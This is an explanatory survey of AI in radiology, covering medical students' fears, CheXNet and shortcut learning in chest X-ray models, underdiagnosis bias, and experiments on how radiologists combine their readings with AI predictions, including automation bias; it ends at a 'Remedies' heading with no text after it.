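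In March 2018, Bo Gong of Vancouver General Hospital and colleagues invited students at all 17 Canadian medical schools to take an online survey, and 322 did. According to HealthExec's *AI causing anxiety for some medical students*, 68% thought AI would reduce the demand for radiologists and 29% thought it would replace them in the foreseeable future. One sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said AI would stop them from doing so. Radiology Business' *Rise of AI keeping some medical students away from radiology* puts their number at 14, which implies a group of only about 84. But *Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology* reports that a later survey across 32 American medical schools found the same fraction.

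Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) surveyed British medical students for *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* and received 484 responses from 19 of the 34 medical schools. AI made 49% of respondents less likely to consider radiology, by their own account, while 27% disagreed that it had this effect. The 49% figure probably overstates how many students AI deterred, because a student who had never wanted to be a radiologist could also have agreed. The 45 students who had received some teaching about AI were more willing to consider radiology. Teaching may correct exaggerated fears, but none of it was compulsory, so students already interested in radiology may have sought it out.

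Brandes, D'Ippolito and colleagues avoided this problem in *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* (2020) by asking students in São Paulo whether they had ever considered the field. Of 101 respondents, 26 had. Of those 26, 11 had given up the idea because of AI and 7 for other reasons. The share who gave up the idea because of AI is much larger than in Canada or the United States, but it is based on so few students that it could easily be far off.

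German medical students were less worried about AI. The European Society of Radiology's *A survey of medical students' attitude toward AI* reports that they did not expect it to replace radiologists. They may have differed from students elsewhere only in degree, since *AI innovation scares medical students away from radiology* reports that 38% of students in Germany had concerns, compared with 49% in Britain, 53% in the United States and 56% in Canada.

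All these surveys record what students said, and most who answered had chosen to take part. There is less evidence about what students did. Radiology fell from the most attractive specialty to new residents in France in 2012 to the seventh in 2017, and *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology* links the fall to the promotion of AI. The forecasts of 2016 came too late to explain most of the fall. Brandes and colleagues mention an American College of Radiology survey that found a 7% fall in demand for radiology residencies in 2018, but they say AI's influence on it was unclear. At their own university in São Paulo, the 12 radiology places attracted many candidates in 2019, as they had in 2015.

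The worry has continued past the original deadlines. About 28% of students in *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology* said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. In a 2026 survey of Palestinian students, *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, 32% still expected AI to replace radiologists within their lifetime, although 60% expected it to make radiologists more capable and efficient.

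## 2017 to 2022: High test scores, and what happened at other hospitals

The 2016 forecasters assumed that a program that read scans accurately in tests would also do so in hospitals. Over the next six years, many programs scored as well as radiologists in tests. Researchers then did external validation, testing some of these programs, or close copies, on scans from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. The scores often fell, mostly because of what the networks had learned from their training data.

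### CheXNet and the four radiologists

The best-known early program, CheXNet, came from Stanford in November 2017. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported that it detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. Their co-authors included Andrew Ng and Curtis Langlotz, who made very different forecasts about the profession.

The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients at the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program labeled the images from the radiologists' written reports, without anyone rereading the images. It searched the reports for words naming any of 14 conditions and tried to skip sentences that ruled a condition out. Rajpurkar's team counted X-rays labeled with pneumonia as positive and all others as negative.

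The team put 98,637 images in the training set, 6,351 in the validation set and 420 in the test set, with no patient in more than one of them. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, less than 1% of the pixels in the original. The network had 121 layers and started with weights from training on ordinary photographs. Only about 1.2% of the collection carried the pneumonia label, so the team weighted the loss to keep the network from simply answering "no" every time:

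L = −w₊ · y · log(p) − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here *y* is 1 for an X-ray labelled pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the network's estimated probability of pneumonia. The weight w₊ is the share of negative images in the training set, and w₋ is the share of positive ones. An error on an X-ray with pneumonia therefore counted roughly 80 times as much as an equally large error on one without it.

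For the comparison, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience labelled the 420 test images. There was no laboratory result to settle who had pneumonia, so the team scored each reader against the others using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

If two readers each flag 100 X-rays and agree on 39 of them, the F1 score is 0.39. The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. CheXNet scored 0.435. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.084, which barely excludes zero.

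These scores measure agreement, not correctness. The radiologists agreed rather poorly with one another, so a program that gave typical answers could agree with each of them more than they agreed among themselves. One of the four also scored higher than CheXNet. The radiologists worked without the patient's history or the side view, and up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. The test images came from the same hospital as the training images. The result supports a claim that CheXNet was about as good as one of these radiologists at a narrow, artificial version of the task.

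### What the labels meant

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, checked the labels against the images, reviewing 50 X-rays from each category under two rules. The lenient rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the condition, and the strict rule was closer to clinical practice.

| Label in ChestX-ray14 | Correct, lenient rule | Correct, strict rule | Original estimate by the collection's developers |
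|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | None |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The labels were unreliable partly because radiologists do not list everything visible in their reports. A report may say only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray, and then even perfect text-searching software would label the image wrongly. The emphysema label failed because the software mistook subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, for the lung disease in 86% of cases.

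CheXNet's highest AUC on any of the 14 conditions was 0.937, for emphysema. The network had apparently become very good at predicting a label that mostly marked something other than emphysema, and the score did not reveal this because the test labels came from the same software. This criticism does not apply to the pneumonia comparison, since the radiologists labelled those 420 images themselves. Oakden-Rayner's figures are also one person's judgment, and pneumonia is often impossible to tell from similar shadows without knowing the patient's symptoms.

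CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large successors to ChestX-ray14, also used rule-based software to extract labels from radiology reports, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Collections that experts labelled by hand often have fewer than 1,000 images.

### Google's test on mammograms

Scott McKinney of Google Health and colleagues published a more rigorous study, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, in Nature in January 2020. They used biopsies and follow-up to determine which women had cancer, and compared their system with the decisions radiologists had originally made about 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. The system's false positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 5.7 percentage points on the American mammograms and 1.2 points on the British ones. Its rate of missed cancers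 was lower by 9.4 and 2.7 points, respectively. In a separate reading test, it outperformed all six participating radiologists.

McKinney's team then trained a version on British mammograms alone and tested it on the American ones. It still reduced false positives by 3.5 percentage points and missed cancers by 8.1. This is good evidence that accuracy can carry over to another country, although the advantage was smaller. The American women had all attended one medical centre, and the system read old mammograms, so its results did not affect any woman's care.

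### How a program can score well by recognising the hospital

A model's accuracy can fall at a new hospital because the patients are older or less ill, the machines process images differently, or the radiologists use different criteria for reporting "pneumonia". A less obvious cause is that training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not it has anything to do with disease. The model may therefore rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how someone assembled the data.

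Suppose developers pool X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A treats very sick patients, a third of whom have pneumonia. Hospital B is three times as large, and 1% of its patients have pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Hospital B | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,090 | 10,910 | 12,000 |

Now take a program that cannot see pneumonia at all but can tell the hospitals apart. It gives every X-ray from A a score of 1 and every X-ray from B a score of 0. Pairing each patient who has pneumonia with each who does not gives 1,090 × 10,910 = 11,891,900 pairs. The program ranks a pair correctly when the sick patient is from A and the healthy one from B, which happens 1,000 × 8,910 = 8,910,000 times. It gets 90 × 2,000 = 180,000 pairs the wrong way round. In the other 2,801,900 pairs both patients come from the same hospital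 and the scores tie, and a tie counts as half:

AUC = (8,910,000 + ½ × 2,801,900) / 11,891,900 ≈ 0.87

A program that flagged everyone from hospital A would have a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 82%. But its AUC within either hospital would be 0.5, and it would do no better than chance at a third hospital.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and trained it separately on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both combined. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, 1.0% of which showed pneumonia, as an outside test.

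| Trained on | AUC at the NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals' images separately. Much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart, since sorting the X-rays by hospital and ignoring the images gave an AUC of 0.861. In Indiana, the threshold that caught 38 of the 39 pneumonia cases also flagged about 2,900 people without pneumonia, or 77% of them.

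Zech's team trained a network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technologists place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Mount Sinai's emergency department and wards used machines from different manufacturers, and a network told their portable X-rays apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a program trained only on one hospital's patients can still learn to use the type of machine as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

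The researchers tested this explanation by drawing sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When each hospital had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment is much stronger evidence than the original comparison because it rules out most other differences between the sets.

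Internal scores were clearly higher than external ones in three of five comparisons. In the other two, models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, although 39 cases are too few to rule out a moderate drop.

### Shortcuts in the COVID-19 programs

The pandemic made this error especially likely. Developers needed COVID-19 X-rays quickly and gathered them from journal figures and websites, then took their negative examples from older collections such as ChestX-ray14. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also separated positive from negative images.

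DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built such a set with 408 COVID-19 images and trained networks the way recent papers had (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020 preprint, published in 2021). The networks did very well on held-out images from the same set but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set showed a similar drop, even though a single research team had published the Spanish data.

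To find out what the networks used, the team made maps of the pixels that contributed most to each answer. The lungs showed up on some maps, but so did the left and right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on their figures, and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the side marker of a positive image with that of a negative one, which shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the picture, where they appeared more often in positive images, raised the odds.

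Some shortcuts work at other hospitals too. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the test hospital, a network could use sex to score well in an external test without detecting signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation may not be enough to catch a program that relies on shortcuts. This is a fair warning, but external tests are still necessary, since one exposed the problem here.

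More careful data collection helps with some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look only for differences in sharpness and contrast. They found such differences in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was part of the Spanish data in which DeGrave's networks had found other shortcuts, so a collection that passes this check can still contain others.

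### Failures that an average conceals

A program that works at a new hospital may still fail for one kind of patient there. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different. If the common kind is easy to see, the average score mostly reflects how well the program detects that kind, and it can be high even if the program misses the rarer ones.

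Their most serious example was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung, which may collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In ChestX-ray14, 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had a drain. A copy of CheXNet reached an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The untreated patients are the ones in danger. A program that partly detects drains would be least useful in an emergency department, where nobody has inserted one yet.

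Even with good labels, a program with a high overall score could do worse on some kinds of cases. A program from the Royal Adelaide Hospital found hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for one uncommon type. Radiologists need less help with obvious fractures than with subtle ones. Lower accuracy on some findings can be harmless. On a set of bone X-rays, a program had an AUC of 0.98 for implanted hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which is rarely urgent.

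Researchers can find such groups by listing the subtypes in advance and labeling them all, but this is slow and misses any type nobody thought of. A radiologist can also look through the program's mistakes for a pattern, which is how Oakden-Rayner noticed the drains. A third method uses software to sort the images into clusters by the network's internal features and compare error rates. This worked well on the pneumothorax images, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, but the clusters barely separated the subtypes on the bone X-rays.

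### Missed disease by sex, race and insurance

Hospitals record some patient groups, so researchers can check results for those groups directly. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the three combined (707,626 images). They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease label whom the networks classified as "no finding".

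In MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital that records race and insurance, the networks missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups, and it was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. If the networks had just been less accurate for these groups, they would have made more errors of both kinds, so they were biased towards labelling these patients healthy.

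In ChestX-ray14, by contrast, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. The team attributes this partly to small numbers, as the over-80 estimate came from 37 images, and partly to the unusual NIH hospital, which admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers study.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish than the gap itself. The networks learned from labels taken from doctors' reports, which would be biased if doctors overlook disease more often in some patients. The researchers also used one threshold for everyone. Groups with little disease tend to get lower scores, so more of their sick members are likely to fall below a shared threshold. Lowering the threshold for such a group would even out the missed cases, but it would also raise false alarms in that group, and the software would need data on which patients belong to it.

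Different measures of fairness can also give opposite results. Suppose a program wrongly clears 30% of sick young patients and 15% of sick old ones, and correctly clears 80% of healthy people in both groups. If 10% of the young and 60% of the old are sick, then 4% of the cleared young patients are sick, against 22% of the cleared old ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found such reversals by age and sex. They chose the underdiagnosis rate as their main measure because a sick patient whom software clears may wait longest for treatment. That is a good reason if a hospital uses the software to sort its queue.

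Newer models still underdiagnose some groups of patients more than others. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that the underdiagnosis rate of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### The reviews of 2021

In a 2021 review in the BMJ, Karoline Freeman and colleagues assessed 12 studies of AI in breast screening, with 131,822 women. Three large studies compared 36 AI systems with radiologists' original decisions. Of these systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. In five small studies, AI was more accurate than a single radiologist, but these covered only 1,086 women in total, and Freeman's team rated them at high risk of bias. None of the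 12 studies had tested AI prospectively in a screening programme.

The large comparisons probably favoured the radiologists somewhat. Women mostly had biopsies because radiologists had recalled them, so a cancer that only the AI flagged might not count until it caused symptoms. This could explain why an AI system did slightly worse than the radiologists, but it is unlikely to explain why 34 of 36 did worse.

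In *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Michael Roberts of the University of Cambridge and colleagues reviewed studies of COVID-19 programs. They found 2,212 studies from 2020 and kept the 62 that passed a quality check, none of which described a model fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, so a network could separate the groups by recognising a child's chest. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names this kind of error, called shortcut learning, as a major reason why the pandemic produced so few usable models.

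### External validation in 2025 and 2026

AuntMinnieEurope's *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing* (2026), about a journal editor's view of the field, describes significant gains in the rigour and reproducibility of research since then. Testing of commercial products has lagged behind. Mousa reports that 38% of the 2024 models whose developers disclosed the number of test sites had data from a single hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurred or oddly angled images and uncertain diagnoses out of their tests, which makes the tests easier than daily work. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

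A model's performance can also vary within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. The two sets covered much of the same period, but the second continued for almost eleven months after the first ended.

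Finding hidden groups is still a research problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes a way to look for them when hospitals have not recorded the relevant details about patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains why clustering often fails to find them. Training pushes a network to ignore differences in how a machine took the image, so these differences may not show up in the network's internal features even when they cause errors.

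Prostate MRI is an example of how the better work has progressed. In 2024 developers trained a system called PI-CAI on 9,207 examinations from the Netherlands and, according to *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI*, tested it on 1,000 from the Netherlands and Norway. A larger test of its successor, PI-CAI-2B, appeared in the journal Radiology in October 2026. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports that Anindo Saha of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues trained the system on 18,471 scans and tested it on three outside groups of men, one with suspected cancer and two from population screening.

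| Outside group | Men | AUC | AI against radiologists at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME (suspected cancer) | 476 | 0.86 | Not reported |
| STHLM3-MRI (screening) | 1,108 | 0.89 | Over 26% more high-grade cancers, more than twice the unnecessary biopsies |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM (screening) | 390 | 0.84 | Similar number of significant cancers, over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies |

The AUC stayed high in all three groups, unlike in many of the chest X-ray studies, but the effect of using the system varied. The same threshold led to fewer biopsies in one screening group and more than doubled them in the other, which had the highest AUC. A hospital that adopted the published threshold could not know in advance whether it would do fewer biopsies or more. Saha's team concludes that the system is comparable to standard radiology readings, and recommends that hospitals test it on their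 own patients and keep monitoring it after installation.

The reason for a scan can affect a program's accuracy as much as the hospital does. In *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026), another prostate program had an AUC of 0.813 across 600 patients and a significantly lower one for men on active surveillance. Doctors are monitoring a known, usually low-risk cancer in these men to see whether it has become more dangerous, which may be harder to judge than whether there is a cancer at all.

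## 2018 to 2025: Radiologists working with AI

Langlotz's forecast about radiologists who use AI depends on a radiologist and a program doing better together than either would alone. The radiologist would catch the program's mistakes, including those that appear only at a new hospital, and the program would catch what the radiologist overlooked. Experiments have since shown that AI changes radiologists' answers but does not reliably improve them.

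### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran the most informative of these experiments. They published a first version in 2023. The team, mostly economists, recruited 227 radiologists, the majority through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist worked under four conditions:

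- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray with the AI's predictions
- the X-ray with the patient's history, meaning the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results
- the X-ray with both

The AI, a network trained on the CheXpert collection, gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists also gave probabilities, using a slider, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and saw no patient twice. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, each read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it. In the last two groups, researchers can compare the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI's answer.

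Most findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to estimate the probability of each finding in each patient. They counted a finding as present if the average estimate was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel, which could miss the same things as other radiologists. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, a white patch where the lung should contain air, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

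The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that optimally combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading reached 0.88, so each had information that the other lacked. But the radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's predictions, which moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but not significantly closer to the panel's verdict. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average distance from the verdict by 4%. This supports the common argument that doctors know things the software does not, although the gain is small.

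The average was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI's probability of a finding was close to zero, and when they had been unsure themselves. They got worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, and when they had already been confident that a finding was absent. Extra information should never hurt someone who weighs it correctly, so the radiologists must have been weighing it incorrectly.

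### The ideal way to combine two readings

The correct calculation is easiest in log-odds. A probability *p* has log-odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. On this scale, new evidence is something to add or subtract:

log-odds after seeing the AI = log-odds from one's own reading + ln(R)

R compares how often the AI gives this score to patients with the disease and to patients without it, counting only patients whom the radiologist would have judged the same way. This restriction is necessary because the radiologist and the AI have looked at the same X-ray. If a faint shadow made the radiologist suspicious and also raised the AI's score, treating the score as new evidence would count the shadow twice.

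In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have an airspace opacity. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the probability of an opacity at 30%. The AI then gives 40%.

| | With an opacity | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Of these, given 40% by the AI | 60 | 90 |
| Patients this radiologist puts at 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Of these, given 40% by the AI | 15 | 70 |

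Among all patients, 30% of those with an opacity and about 11% of those without get a score of 40% from the AI. The ratio is 2.67, so this score would be evidence of an opacity for someone who had not seen the X-ray. Among the patients to whom this radiologist gives a 30% chance of an opacity, 25% of those with an opacity and 50% of those without get that score. The ratio is 0.5, so for this radiologist the score is evidence against an opacity. Most of these patients have some shadow that raises the AI's score, and those with a real opacity usually score higher than 40%.

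The radiologist starts with log odds of ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85. Adding ln(0.5) = −0.69 gives −1.54, which corresponds to a probability of 18%. This matches the table, where 15 of the 85 patients in the last row have an opacity.

### Two errors

Agarwal's team used the radiologists who had read the same patients with and without AI to estimate what people do instead. They allowed for a weight on each source of evidence:

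log-odds reported = d × log-odds from own reading + b × evidence from the AI

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *d* = 1 and *b* = 1. The estimates were 0.88 for the radiologists' own reading and 0.26 for the AI, so they gave the AI far too little weight. The model that fitted their behaviour best also used the ratio for all patients, 2.67 in the example, instead of the ratio for patients they would have judged alike. In other words, they treated the AI as an independent second opinion. The same example shows the effect of each error:

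| How the radiologist uses the AI's score | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | −0.85 | 30% |
| Combines it correctly | −0.85 − 0.69 = −1.54 | 18% |
| Gives it too little weight | 0.88 × (−0.85) + 0.26 × (−0.69) = −0.93 | 28% |
| Treats it as independent | −0.85 + 0.98 = 0.13 | 53% |
| Makes both errors | 0.88 × (−0.85) + 0.26 × 0.98 = −0.49 | 38% |

A radiologist who makes both errors ends up at 38%, further from the correct 18% than if the AI had been switched off.

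This harm comes from treating the AI as independent of the radiologist's own reading. Underweighting the AI could not have caused it alone. Radiologists who give the AI too little weight, but their own reading full weight, move in the right direction but not far enough, so every decision they change should have changed. In 22.5% of the readings, the correct adjustment and the one that ignored the overlap pointed in opposite directions, as in the example, and AI moved the radiologists' probabilities 4.2 points further from the panel's verdict. In 25.1%, the radiologists should have moved at least as far as the independent calculation implied, and AI brought them 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, they were moving in the right direction but could overshoot, and AI took them 3.2 points further away.

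Training radiologists to trust the AI more is therefore risky. If the training did nothing about the overlap, the radiologist in the example would move from 38% towards 53%. Radiologists would need to learn the less intuitive skill of asking whether a score is high or low for a patient who already looks like this one.

The team registered the main comparisons in advance, but not the model behind these estimates. Although the model describes average behaviour, individual weights varied a lot, and 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. A separate analysis of the same data, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also finds that radiologists underweight AI. The AI in the experiment gave only probabilities. A tool that also marked where on the image it had found something might be easier for radiologists to combine with their own reading.

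Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly divide cases between them instead of working on them together. They calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with AI, depending on the cost of a missed finding. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it cost a great deal, radiologists should decide about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. The calculation covers one finding at a time, though an X-ray can show many. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way even if they knew they were getting only the cases the AI could not settle.

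### Which radiologists gain

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 radiologists from the same project across 15 findings. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. AI's effect ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3.

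Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools predicted which radiologists would gain from AI. Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more than stronger ones, which contradicts a common assumption and some earlier research.

The earlier research may have mistaken regression to the mean for improvement from AI. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some unassisted readings looks weak, and will probably do better next time with or without help. If researchers use the same patients to measure both skill and improvement, they wrongly attribute this change to AI. When Yu's team deliberately used the same patients for both, each extra point of unassisted error appeared to add about a third of a point to the improvement from AI. When they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

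The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 readings. The radiologists evidently could not always tell a bad prediction from a good one. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found that radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately gained more from AI.

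Other comparisons are mixed, and the gains are small. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a review of studies of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for junior or senior radiologists. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3% across 240 readings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), 12 screening radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara. With the software, their AUC was 4% higher and they looked longer at the suspicious areas, but their sensitivity and specificity did not change.

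### When the suggestion is wrong

The strongest evidence of automation bias in radiology comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 German and Dutch experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

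| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, but they still gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean needless tests.

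These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. The system was right in all the early cases, which gave them good reason to trust it, and then wrong in 30% of the later ones. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of correct suggestions from the harm of wrong ones.

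This result is compatible with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight, because a radiologist can move too little towards the AI in general and still follow it into some mistakes. Agarwal's team compared radiologists with an ideal reasoner across all cases, while Dratsch's team measured how often they went along with the AI's errors. The form of the advice may also matter, since a single category is easier to adopt than a probability.

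In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the same readers read them again with commercial software from the company Lunit. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

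On the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Alberdi and colleagues had found something similar with the old software in 2004, when readers did worst on cancers that had no mark. But false marks did not mislead these readers, whose specificity on the wrongly marked normal mammograms rose from 21% to 39%. The software shows a score with each mark, so a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them before.

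The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the software had missed, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. The difference is less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which seems too little to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. The absence of marks may instead have reassured readers about cancers they saw, as may have happened in 2004.

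Suppose the software misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as in the British study. Readers would then miss about three more cancers per 100, and AI would have to help them find at least three more among the other 90 to make up for it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the study used a single product and that its readers had little experience of reading with AI.

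Most experiments on other kinds of scan also found that beginners are most at risk of being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each of these percentages is based on only 30 readings. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8% among all participants and by 9.6% among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13% in both groups.

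Experience and a decent score without AI therefore seem to protect radiologists from bad advice, at least partly. In Yu's study, however, neither predicted how much radiologists gained from AI overall, possibly because those most easily misled by a wrong prediction also gain most from a right one.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, and covered more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though some still rejected half and others hardly any. They may have learned when the software was right, or they may have begun checking it less carefully. Rejection rates cannot distinguish these explanations because they do not show whether the radiologist or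 the AI was right.

### Remedies

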